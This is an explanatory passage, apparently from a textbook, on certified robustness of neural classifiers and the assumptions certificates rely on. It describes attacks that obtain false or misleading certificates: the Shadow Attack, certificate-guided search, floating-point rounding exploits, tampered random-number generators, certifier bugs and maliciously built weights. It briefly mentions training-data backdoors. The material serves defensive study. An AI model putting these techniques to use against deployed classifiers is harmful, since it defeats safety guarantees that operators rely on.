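Interval bounds can cover all combinations of permitted word substitutions at once. A network first turns each word into a list of numbers. The verifier finds the lowest and highest value of each number over the permitted words, then computes the resulting ranges through each layer, as it would for pixels. Jia and colleagues trained networks with such bounds in 2019. On film reviews, these networks kept 75% accuracy when an attacker searched for the most damaging substitutions, compared with 8% after ordinary training.

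Attackers may also insert or delete words, which moves everything that follows. Smoothing can handle this by deleting words at random. Suppose the system deletes each word with probability $q$, classifies what is left, and takes a vote over many repetitions. An attacker makes $r$ edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one word. With probability at least $q^r$, the random deletions remove every word that the edits touched, and the original and the altered text then leave the same remainder. The leading class can therefore lose at most $1 - q^r$ of the vote, and it keeps its majority if

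$$p - (1 - q^r) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.99$, the label is safe against any six edits. With $q = 0.99$, it is safe against any 66, but the classifier must then classify the text from about one word in a hundred.

Malware detectors can tolerate such heavy deletion because they read a program as a long sequence of bytes. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that a smoothed detector had 91% certified accuracy for edits of up to 128 bytes. That is a strong result for edits of that size, but malware authors can often add far more bytes without affecting how the program runs.

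An attacker's edits also can't always be undone by other allowed edits. If the attacker may only insert words, getting back to the original text requires deleting them. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore check whether the received text is robust to deletions.

There is no agreed set of changes that a certificate should cover for open-ended requests to a chatbot. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning, so no limit on the number of edits separates harmless changes from important ones. Gilmer and colleagues note that no obvious function can decide whether a change preserves content. Someone who writes the entire prompt also has no original to stay close to. Because a chatbot doesn't choose its answers from a fixed list of labels, designers would also have to define which answers count as the same.

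### Several sets at once

If an attacker can choose between a sticker and faint noise, an image is guaranteed safe only if certificates for the same system cover both. If the sticker certificate covers images 1 to 6 and the noise certificate covers images 4 to 8, only images 4 to 6 are guaranteed safe from this attacker. Pairing a certificate from PatchCleanser with one from a smoothed classifier doesn't help, because the two systems may disagree about an altered image. Even two certificates for one system don't cover a sticker combined with noise, because that image belongs to neither perturbation set.

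PatchCleanser can cover more kinds of patch by using more masks. Xiang and colleagues considered an attacker who may use any rectangle of up to 1% of the picture, from a line one pixel thick to a square. Six mask shapes are enough to cover all of these. A patch of 10 by 50 pixels, for instance, fits inside the shape of 12 by 83. For two patches, they used every combination of two masks as a single mask, so a certificate requires correct labels under up to four masks at once. With 36 basic masks, that would mean 66,711 masked images instead of 666. The table gives certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images:

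| The attacker may use | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the picture | 68.2% |
| Any one rectangle, up to 1% | 49.8% |
| One square, 2% | 63.2% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8% |

Splitting the same area into two patches costs 17 points.

### When the set is too large

A larger set of allowed changes may include images whose correct label has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call these invariance-based adversarial examples. For example, an attacker turns an image of a 3 into a 5, and the classifier still answers "3".

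Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest image that people would put in another class. A certificate with a radius larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ covers that image too, so even a correct proof guarantees that the classifier will give it the same label as $x$, which is wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues produced such images from MNIST digits in two ways. A program looked for the closest training image of another digit, after small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled the results. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

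| ℓ∞ limit | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A limit of 0.4 allows an attacker to dim a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4, leaving little of the original contrast. One published network had a proven accuracy of 87% at this limit. The network gave the original label to 96% of the program's images but agreed with the human labelers on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%). It agreed with the labelers on 12% of the hand-made images.

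Smaller limits reduce the problem but do not remove it. At 0.3, people relabeled 21 of the program's 100 images. An undefended network gave the new label for a third of those 21, and a network trained on PGD examples at 0.3 gave it for none. The sample is small, but networks trained with larger limits consistently matched people's labels less often. Tramèr and colleagues think the data is partly the cause. MNIST digits are so clean and well centered that a network can classify them using crude cues, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8. A change of 0.4 can leave such a cue intact even when people no longer see the same digit.

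Larger images have the same problem at other distances. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is nearly invisible, so a single ℓ2 limit of 19 would cover both changes. Current ImageNet certificates stop at a radius of about 3, although a change much smaller than 19 can make a small object disappear. On CIFAR-10, the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 may already be too large for some pictures, because Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 altered test images that no longer clearly showed their original class.

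A distance that matched human judgment would solve the problem, since every image would be closer to images of its own class than to any image of another class. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that such a distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, since anyone who had it could label every image correctly by picking the nearest of one example from each class.

### Choosing a radius

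The application determines the smallest and largest sets of changes a certificate should cover. The certificate should cover any change that attackers can make without defeating their own purpose, and it should exclude any change that alters the correct answer.

For a sticker on a sign, measurement gives the lower limit on the patch size a certificate must cover. Saxena and colleagues certify against a patch 20 pixels wide in a picture 128 pixels wide. If a sign 60 centimeters across fills the picture, the patch corresponds to a sticker about 9 centimeters wide. A 15-centimeter sticker would be 32 pixels wide, so the certificate would not apply.

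When designers are unsure of the patch size, a high estimate is safer because it only weakens the results, whereas a low one can void the guarantee. Designing PatchCleanser for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, four times the area of the 2% patch, lowers its certified accuracy on ImageNet from 62.1% to 46.1% and hardly affects its clean accuracy. For a patch half as wide and half as high as the image, its certified accuracy is still 20.5%.

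For faint changes to a whole picture, designers can show people altered pictures to find out when viewers notice the change and when they would give a different label. The distance between images of different classes also sets a rough upper limit on the radius. If two such images are a distance $D$ apart, no classifier can be correct and certified on both at a radius of $D/2$, because the image halfway between them would need both labels. Most pairs of MNIST digits have a pixel that is white in one and black in the other, which puts the limit near an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5. The network certified at a radius of 0.4 was below this limit and still disagreed with people, so the limit can only rule out the most unreasonable radii.

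Cullen and colleagues point out that an ℓp radius of 2 means little without knowing how far apart a dataset's images are, since all the images in one dataset might lie within that distance of each other, while in another dataset no two might. Researchers have often paid little attention to the choice of radius. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) looked at 22 papers from three leading conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one limit on perturbation size. The paper recommends plotting the whole robustness curve and choosing any single limit with the dataset in mind.

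Sometimes the two limits conflict, because attackers can easily make changes large enough to alter the correct answer for some images. No single radius works in that case, so the designer needs a differently shaped set or protection outside the classifier. For example, Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a voice assistant could notify its owner whenever it receives a command. A self-driving car already has to handle missing stop signs, since the wind blows some over.

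## What a certificate assumes about the running system

Even with a well-chosen perturbation set, a certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same around the input the system received. That input may already be an adversarial example, and the prediction may be wrong. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, trustworthy random numbers, correct code and an unaltered network. Researchers have produced false certificates by breaking these assumptions.

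### The received input and the original

Suppose the original image is $x$, the system receives $\hat{x}$, and the certificate for $\hat{x}$ has radius $R$. If the attacker moved the image by at most $R$, then $x$ lies inside the certified set. The classifier therefore gives both images the same label, and the attack has no effect on the label, though the classifier may already have been wrong about $x$. If the attacker moved the image further, $x$ may lie outside the set, where the certificate gives no information about its label.

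In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues describe the extreme case of a classifier that ignores the picture and always gives the same class 75% of the vote. If that class is "cat" and the noise has $\sigma = 0.5$, randomized smoothing certifies every picture at a radius of 0.34, even though only one in ten CIFAR-10 test pictures shows a cat.

Certified accuracy excludes such cases because it counts only correct predictions, but a running system has no labels to check against. The ImageNet results of Zargarbashi and colleagues show how often smoothing certifies a wrong prediction even when nobody has altered the picture:

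| Classifier | ℓ2 radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Share of certified predictions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 10% |
| Vision transformer with denoiser | 0.25 | 79.0% | 55.2% | 30% |
| Vision transformer with denoiser | 0.75 | 59.8% | 48.2% | 19% |

On clean pictures, predictions certified at a larger radius are wrong less often here. An attacker can break this pattern, so an operator can't rely on the radius as a measure of trust when the system may be under attack.

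### Certificates for wrong labels

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed an attack that obtains a large certificate for a wrong label. Their Shadow Attack drops the distance limit and instead penalizes changes that people would notice. It picks a wrong class $t$ and searches for the change $\delta$ that maximizes

$$-L(x+\delta, t) - \lambda_c\, C(\delta) - \lambda_{tv}\, TV(\delta) - \lambda_s\, D(\delta)$$

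$C$ measures the average change in each color channel, $TV$ the differences between changes to neighboring pixels, and $D$ the differences between the changes to red, green and blue. The constants $\lambda$ set the weight of each penalty. The resulting changes look like soft shadows that lighten or darken parts of the picture without changing its colors much.

Against randomized smoothing, the attack averages the loss over 400 noisy copies. This pushes most of the copies towards the same wrong label, and the more of them agree, the larger the certified radius. The table compares the average certified radius of clean images with that of attacked ones:

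| Data | Noise $\sigma$ | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images received larger certificates for their wrong labels than the clean images did at every noise level. Ghiasi and colleagues describe this as the general result, but their ImageNet figures show the opposite at the two higher noise levels. They tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet picture instead of all 999, which may have weakened the attack.

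The attack also works on networks trained with interval bounds. Across nine small CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an average of 33% of attacked images received a certificate for a wrong label, while only 28% of clean images received one for the right label.

All these certificates are true, and the attack shows only that a large radius does not prove an input is genuine. If one image has a certificate for "cat" with radius $R$ and another has one for "dog" with radius $R'$, the two certified sets cannot overlap, because an image in both would need both labels. The images are therefore more than $R + R'$ apart. For a CIFAR-10 image certified at radius 0.47 and an altered version certified for a different label at 0.65, that distance is at least 1.12, so the altered version lies well outside the original's certified set.

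### Certificates that guide an attack

An attacker can also use certificates to find smaller changes that fool the model, as Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Et Tu Certifications*. Suppose an image has a certified radius of 0.5. No adversarial example lies within that distance, so the attacker's first step can be slightly longer than 0.5. If the new image keeps its label with a radius of 0.2, the next step can be slightly longer than 0.2. Once the label changes, the attacker turns back towards the original. If the wrong label has a certified radius of 0.3, the attacker can move back by almost 0.3 with a guarantee that the label will stay wrong.

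The table compares this attack with PGD on smoothed classifiers with $\sigma = 0.5$:

| Data | Attack | Success rate | Median ℓ2 change | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Guided by certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 2.17 |
| ImageNet | Guided by certificates | 63% | 1.14 | 4.49 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 51.46 |

On CIFAR-10, the guided attack needed changes about 10% smaller and took a quarter of the time. The ImageNet medians are harder to compare because they cover only successful attacks, and PGD succeeded on more images, probably including more difficult ones. These results don't make a certificate false, because the attack finds its adversarial examples outside the certified radius.

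*Et Tu Certifications* recommends that operators release only the predicted label. Hiding the radius alone isn't enough for a smoothed classifier, because anyone who knows $\sigma$ and the vote shares can recompute it. But a white-box attacker can compute certificates without the operator's help, so withholding this information slows down only attackers who lack the weights. Those attackers may be able to train a substitute model.

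### "Security theater"

In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They say that terms such as "guarantee" and "certified defense" suggest protection against adversarial examples in general. An operator who believes this may neglect other security measures. They conclude that operators can currently learn something reliable only from the absence of a certificate.

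One reply is that researchers never promised more, since certified accuracy has always referred to labeled test images and a stated set of changes. Another is that partial protection is still useful, because an attacker who faces a certified classifier has to make larger changes, which may be easier to notice or may defeat the attacker's purpose. The position paper considers similar objections, including that certificates are still meant for technical users. It answers that these users also need to understand the limits, and that nontechnical people will eventually rely on the same claims.

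The conclusion about absent certificates goes too far when something outside the classifier limits how much an attacker can change the input. A certificate whose radius covers that limit then shows that any attack failed to change the label, as the position paper itself accepts. When nothing enforces a limit, a certificate's value depends on how much making larger changes hinders the attacker. The Shadow Attack suggests that on photographs it sometimes hinders them very little. Whether operators relax their other defenses is an empirical question, and Cullen and colleagues call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations.

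### Exact arithmetic

The proofs behind certificates use real numbers, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different programs add them in different orders. The same weights and image can therefore produce slightly different logits on different systems.

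Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened a test image until the verifier could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find the allowed change that left the smallest margin. Random adjustments of at most 0.0000002 per pixel value often pushed the changed image across the decision boundary.

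One study tested 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, it found an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out. On CIFAR-10, the count ranged from 6 to 25 of the 32 images, and the highest came from a fast convolution method known for larger rounding errors. The false certificates were for darkened versions of the test images, not the originals.

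Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked certificates for unmodified MNIST images. They moved each image to the edge of its certified radius, in the direction of the nearest decision boundary, and tried many neighboring floating-point values. For the neural networks, they instead found an adversarial example first and checked whether the verifier would certify a radius that included it. Their results were:

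| Certified model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Linear classifiers, highest of 45 | 23.2% |
| Small network, mixed-integer solver | 15.8% |
| Two-class network, β-CROWN | 2.6% |
| Randomized smoothing, highest rate | 21.1% |

The success rate should be zero for the first three models and very close to zero for smoothing. But the computer also rounded the size of the attacker's change, so some of these images may lie just outside the radius. When Jin and colleagues required the true distance to be within the radius, the highest success rate for the linear classifiers fell to 0.16%.

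Most of these errors matter little in practice, because an attacker gains almost nothing from an error in the thirteenth decimal place. But in one linear classifier with extreme inputs and weights, the radius was wrong by about 1,000, so subtracting a small fixed safety margin from every radius does not always work.

A sound repair replaces each number in the calculation with an interval, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and reports the lower end of the final radius. This reduced the success rate against random linear classifiers from about 50% to zero. For neural networks, the calculation also has to allow for rounding in the running network, and Jia and Rinard describe what each approach would cost:

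- Exact fractions would avoid rounding in the verifier, but the network would have to use them too. No deep-learning library they knew of offered this.
- Outward rounding takes less computation, but the guarantee applies only to one way of running the network. A different convolution method or a less precise chip can void it.
- A network could restrict its weights and inner values to multiples of fixed steps. If each exact result is a multiple of a step $s$ and the rounding error is below $s/2$, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. Researchers have studied how to train such networks much less.

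Rounding also undermines randomized smoothing, whose proof requires the noisy copies of nearby images to overlap. If a computer keeps noise to three decimal places, a pixel value of 0.5000 plus noise always has a 0 in the fourth decimal place, while 0.5004 plus positive noise always has a 4. The noisy copies then no longer overlap, and a classifier that uses this digit can tell the two images apart.

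Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed a case in which smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lay 0.8 away. They also produced false certificates on CIFAR-10. Their repaired method assumes only a source of fair coin flips, and it runs at essentially the same speed as ordinary smoothing when inputs take a limited set of values, as image files do. For the classifiers they tested, the two methods gave nearly the same certificates, so the fault seems to matter mainly when someone builds a classifier to exploit it.

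### Honest random numbers

An attacker who can influence the random number generator breaks that assumption. For the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$ gave a radius of 0.90, the exact distance to the decision boundary. If an attacker alters the generator so that the noise is half as strong, 99.98% of noisy copies keep their label instead of 96.4%. The certification formula still uses $\sigma = 0.5$, so it gives a radius of about 1.8, twice the true distance.

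A simple check would reveal a change in the noise's standard deviation. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) constructs two attacks that are harder to detect. They replace the noise distribution behind randomized smoothing, but the altered generator still passes NIST's official randomness tests with their default settings. The paper argues for stricter standards.

Operators can draw the noise from a cryptographically secure generator that only they control, and test the finished noise as well as the raw random bits. The main drawback is speed. Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies takes about 15 billion random numbers, so designers prefer fast generators.

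### Correct code

A correct proof does not help if the program that applies it has a bug. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three exploitable flaws in a published certifier for Lipschitz networks.

The first flaw made the program miscalculate the Lipschitz constant of networks with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. The two changes cancel, so the network behaves as before. But the program now reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

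The second flaw allowed any input whose logits were all equal to be certified at any radius. Such an input lies on a decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. An attacker with the weights can find one by gradient descent, and the researchers did so on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The third flaw came from rounding, which could reduce the computed Lipschitz constant of a network with very small weights to zero.

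The certifier's design also had a weakness, because it used power iteration to estimate how far each layer can stretch a vector. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the layer's matrix, and its estimate approaches the true maximum from below. Stopping early therefore makes the constant too small and the radius too large. If the estimate is 0.1% too low in each of 64 layers, the product of the estimates is about 6% too low.

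Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a program against a mathematical specification. Their certifier uses exact fractions and a method that never underestimates the constant. It computes the bounds once, then checks for each input that the largest logit exceeds every other by a large enough margin.

Formally verifying a program reportedly takes about ten times as much work as writing it. The new method for computing the bounds is slower and works only for fully connected ReLU networks, so it does not cover most modern image classifiers. The specification also assumes exact arithmetic, which leaves out rounding in the running network.

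Running attacks inside the certified radius is a less demanding check. Attacking the altered MNIST network would have exposed the first flaw immediately. Testing on ordinary images would probably have missed the second flaw, because it affects only unusual inputs.

### Weights, training data and preprocessing

The altered MNIST network shows why the source of the weights matters. If a company accepts a downloaded network because a verifier certifies it, the supplier has an incentive to look for faults in the verifier. Manipulating only the starting weights can be enough, because the first flaw could survive robust training that began from them.

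Jia and Rinard also built a network to defeat CROWN, the linear-relaxation method. On ordinary networks, CROWN's loose bounds had absorbed the rounding errors, and it certified none of the borderline MNIST images that had exposed MIPVerify. The new network has two logits. One is fixed at 0.0000001, and the other comes from a ReLU unit whose maximum input is zero in exact arithmetic. CROWN correctly proves that this unit stays at zero, so the fixed logit always wins. In the running network, rounding can push the unit's input slightly above zero and reverse the result. They found such inputs for all five ways of running the network. A supplier could multiply both logits by 10 million to make them look normal.

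The fix is to use a verifier that is sound for any weights, which has the drawbacks described above. The operator also has to check that the deployed network is the one the designer certified. Comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the weights is a quick way to do this, but every update to the network requires new certificates.

Certificates for altered inputs also assume that nobody has tampered with the training data. If an attacker adds mislabeled pictures to the training set, the network may learn the wrong labels, and a verifier can then issue valid certificates for those wrong labels. Designers can control where the data comes from and measure accuracy on a separate set of trusted images, which takes time and labeling work. Such a test can still miss a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the label only when a particular pattern appears. Researchers have begun to develop separate certificates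 for attacks on training data.

Preprocessing can change the size of an attack before the image reaches the network. Many systems subtract an average from each pixel value and divide the result by a standard deviation of about 0.25, which makes every change about four times as large. A radius of 0.5 certified after this step covers a change of only about 0.125 in the image the system received. Designers can avoid overstating the radius by treating the preprocessing as part of the network. A Lipschitz certifier then has to multiply its constant by about four, and a smoothed classifier has to add noise to the received image and repeat the preprocessing for every noisy copy.

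### Guarantees that hold on average

All the certificates so far make a claim about one particular input. The quick test that Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed in 2026 instead limits the share of future inputs that cause a certain error. Let $f(x)$ be the label of the original image, $f(\hat{x})$ that of the received image, and $a(\hat{x})$ equal 1 if the test approves the received image and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 5%, the guarantee is

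$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,[f(\hat{x}) \neq f(x)] \cdot a(\hat{x})\,\big] \le 0.05$$

where the inner bracket is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. The average runs over original images, the noise and the choice of calibration images, which are the clean images used to set the test's threshold.

An attacker can make approval more likely, so the calibration has to meet a stricter limit. With noise $\sigma$ and an ℓ2 radius $r$, that limit is

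$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - r/\sigma\big)$$

At $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.14$, the limit is 2.7%. With 500 calibration images, the test may approve at most 12 that the full certificate does not cover. At $r = 0.5$ the limit is 0.41%, which allows one such image. At $r = 0.75$ it is 0.08%, which is too low to establish with 500 images even if there are no errors. This fits the ResNet results, in which the test approved 56% of images at a radius of 0.14, 29% at 0.5, and had no result at 0.75.

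The guarantee allows wrong approvals on up to 5% of all inputs. If the test approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of its approvals could therefore be wrong. In the ResNet experiment at that radius, the measured error was 2.3% of all inputs.

The guarantee also requires the original images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images. An attacker who can choose the starting image may pick the kind on which the test fails most often, so the method is a poor fit for a login system that attackers can probe. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. If the mix of inputs changes, the operator has to recalibrate the test by running the full certificate on a few hundred recent images.

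### A complete certificate

For a CIFAR-10 classifier built as a Lipschitz network, a complete statement about one prediction could read:

> The classifier labeled this picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, "dog". The logit for "dog" is more than 0.20 above every other logit, and the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so the classifier labels every picture within an ℓ2 distance of 36/255 from this one "dog". If the sender started from an original within that distance, the classifier would also have labeled the original "dog". If that label is correct, the original shows a dog.

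The figure of 0.20 is $\sqrt{2} \times 36/255$, from the formula for Lipschitz certificates. The statement depends on these conditions:

| Condition | Who must ensure it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker changes the picture by at most 36/255 | Designer and operator | Evidence about real attackers, or a check outside the classifier |
| The distance refers to the picture as received | Designer | Include all preprocessing in the certified network |
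| The Lipschitz constant is at most 1 | Designer | Calculate an upper bound from the final weights |
| The certifier applies the proof correctly | Certifier's developers | Formal verification, plus attacks inside the radius |
| Rounding cannot change the result | Designer and operator | Bound the rounding error for the hardware and software in use |
| The running network has the certified weights | Operator | Compare fingerprints and certify again after every update |
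| The classifier labels the original correctly | Nobody can guarantee this for a new picture | The designer can estimate how often it holds, using trusted labeled images |

A certificate for a smoothed classifier also assumes that the operator draws fresh noise from the stated distribution and that no attacker can predict or influence that noise. The designer must choose an error probability $\alpha$ small enough for the number of queries the system will receive.
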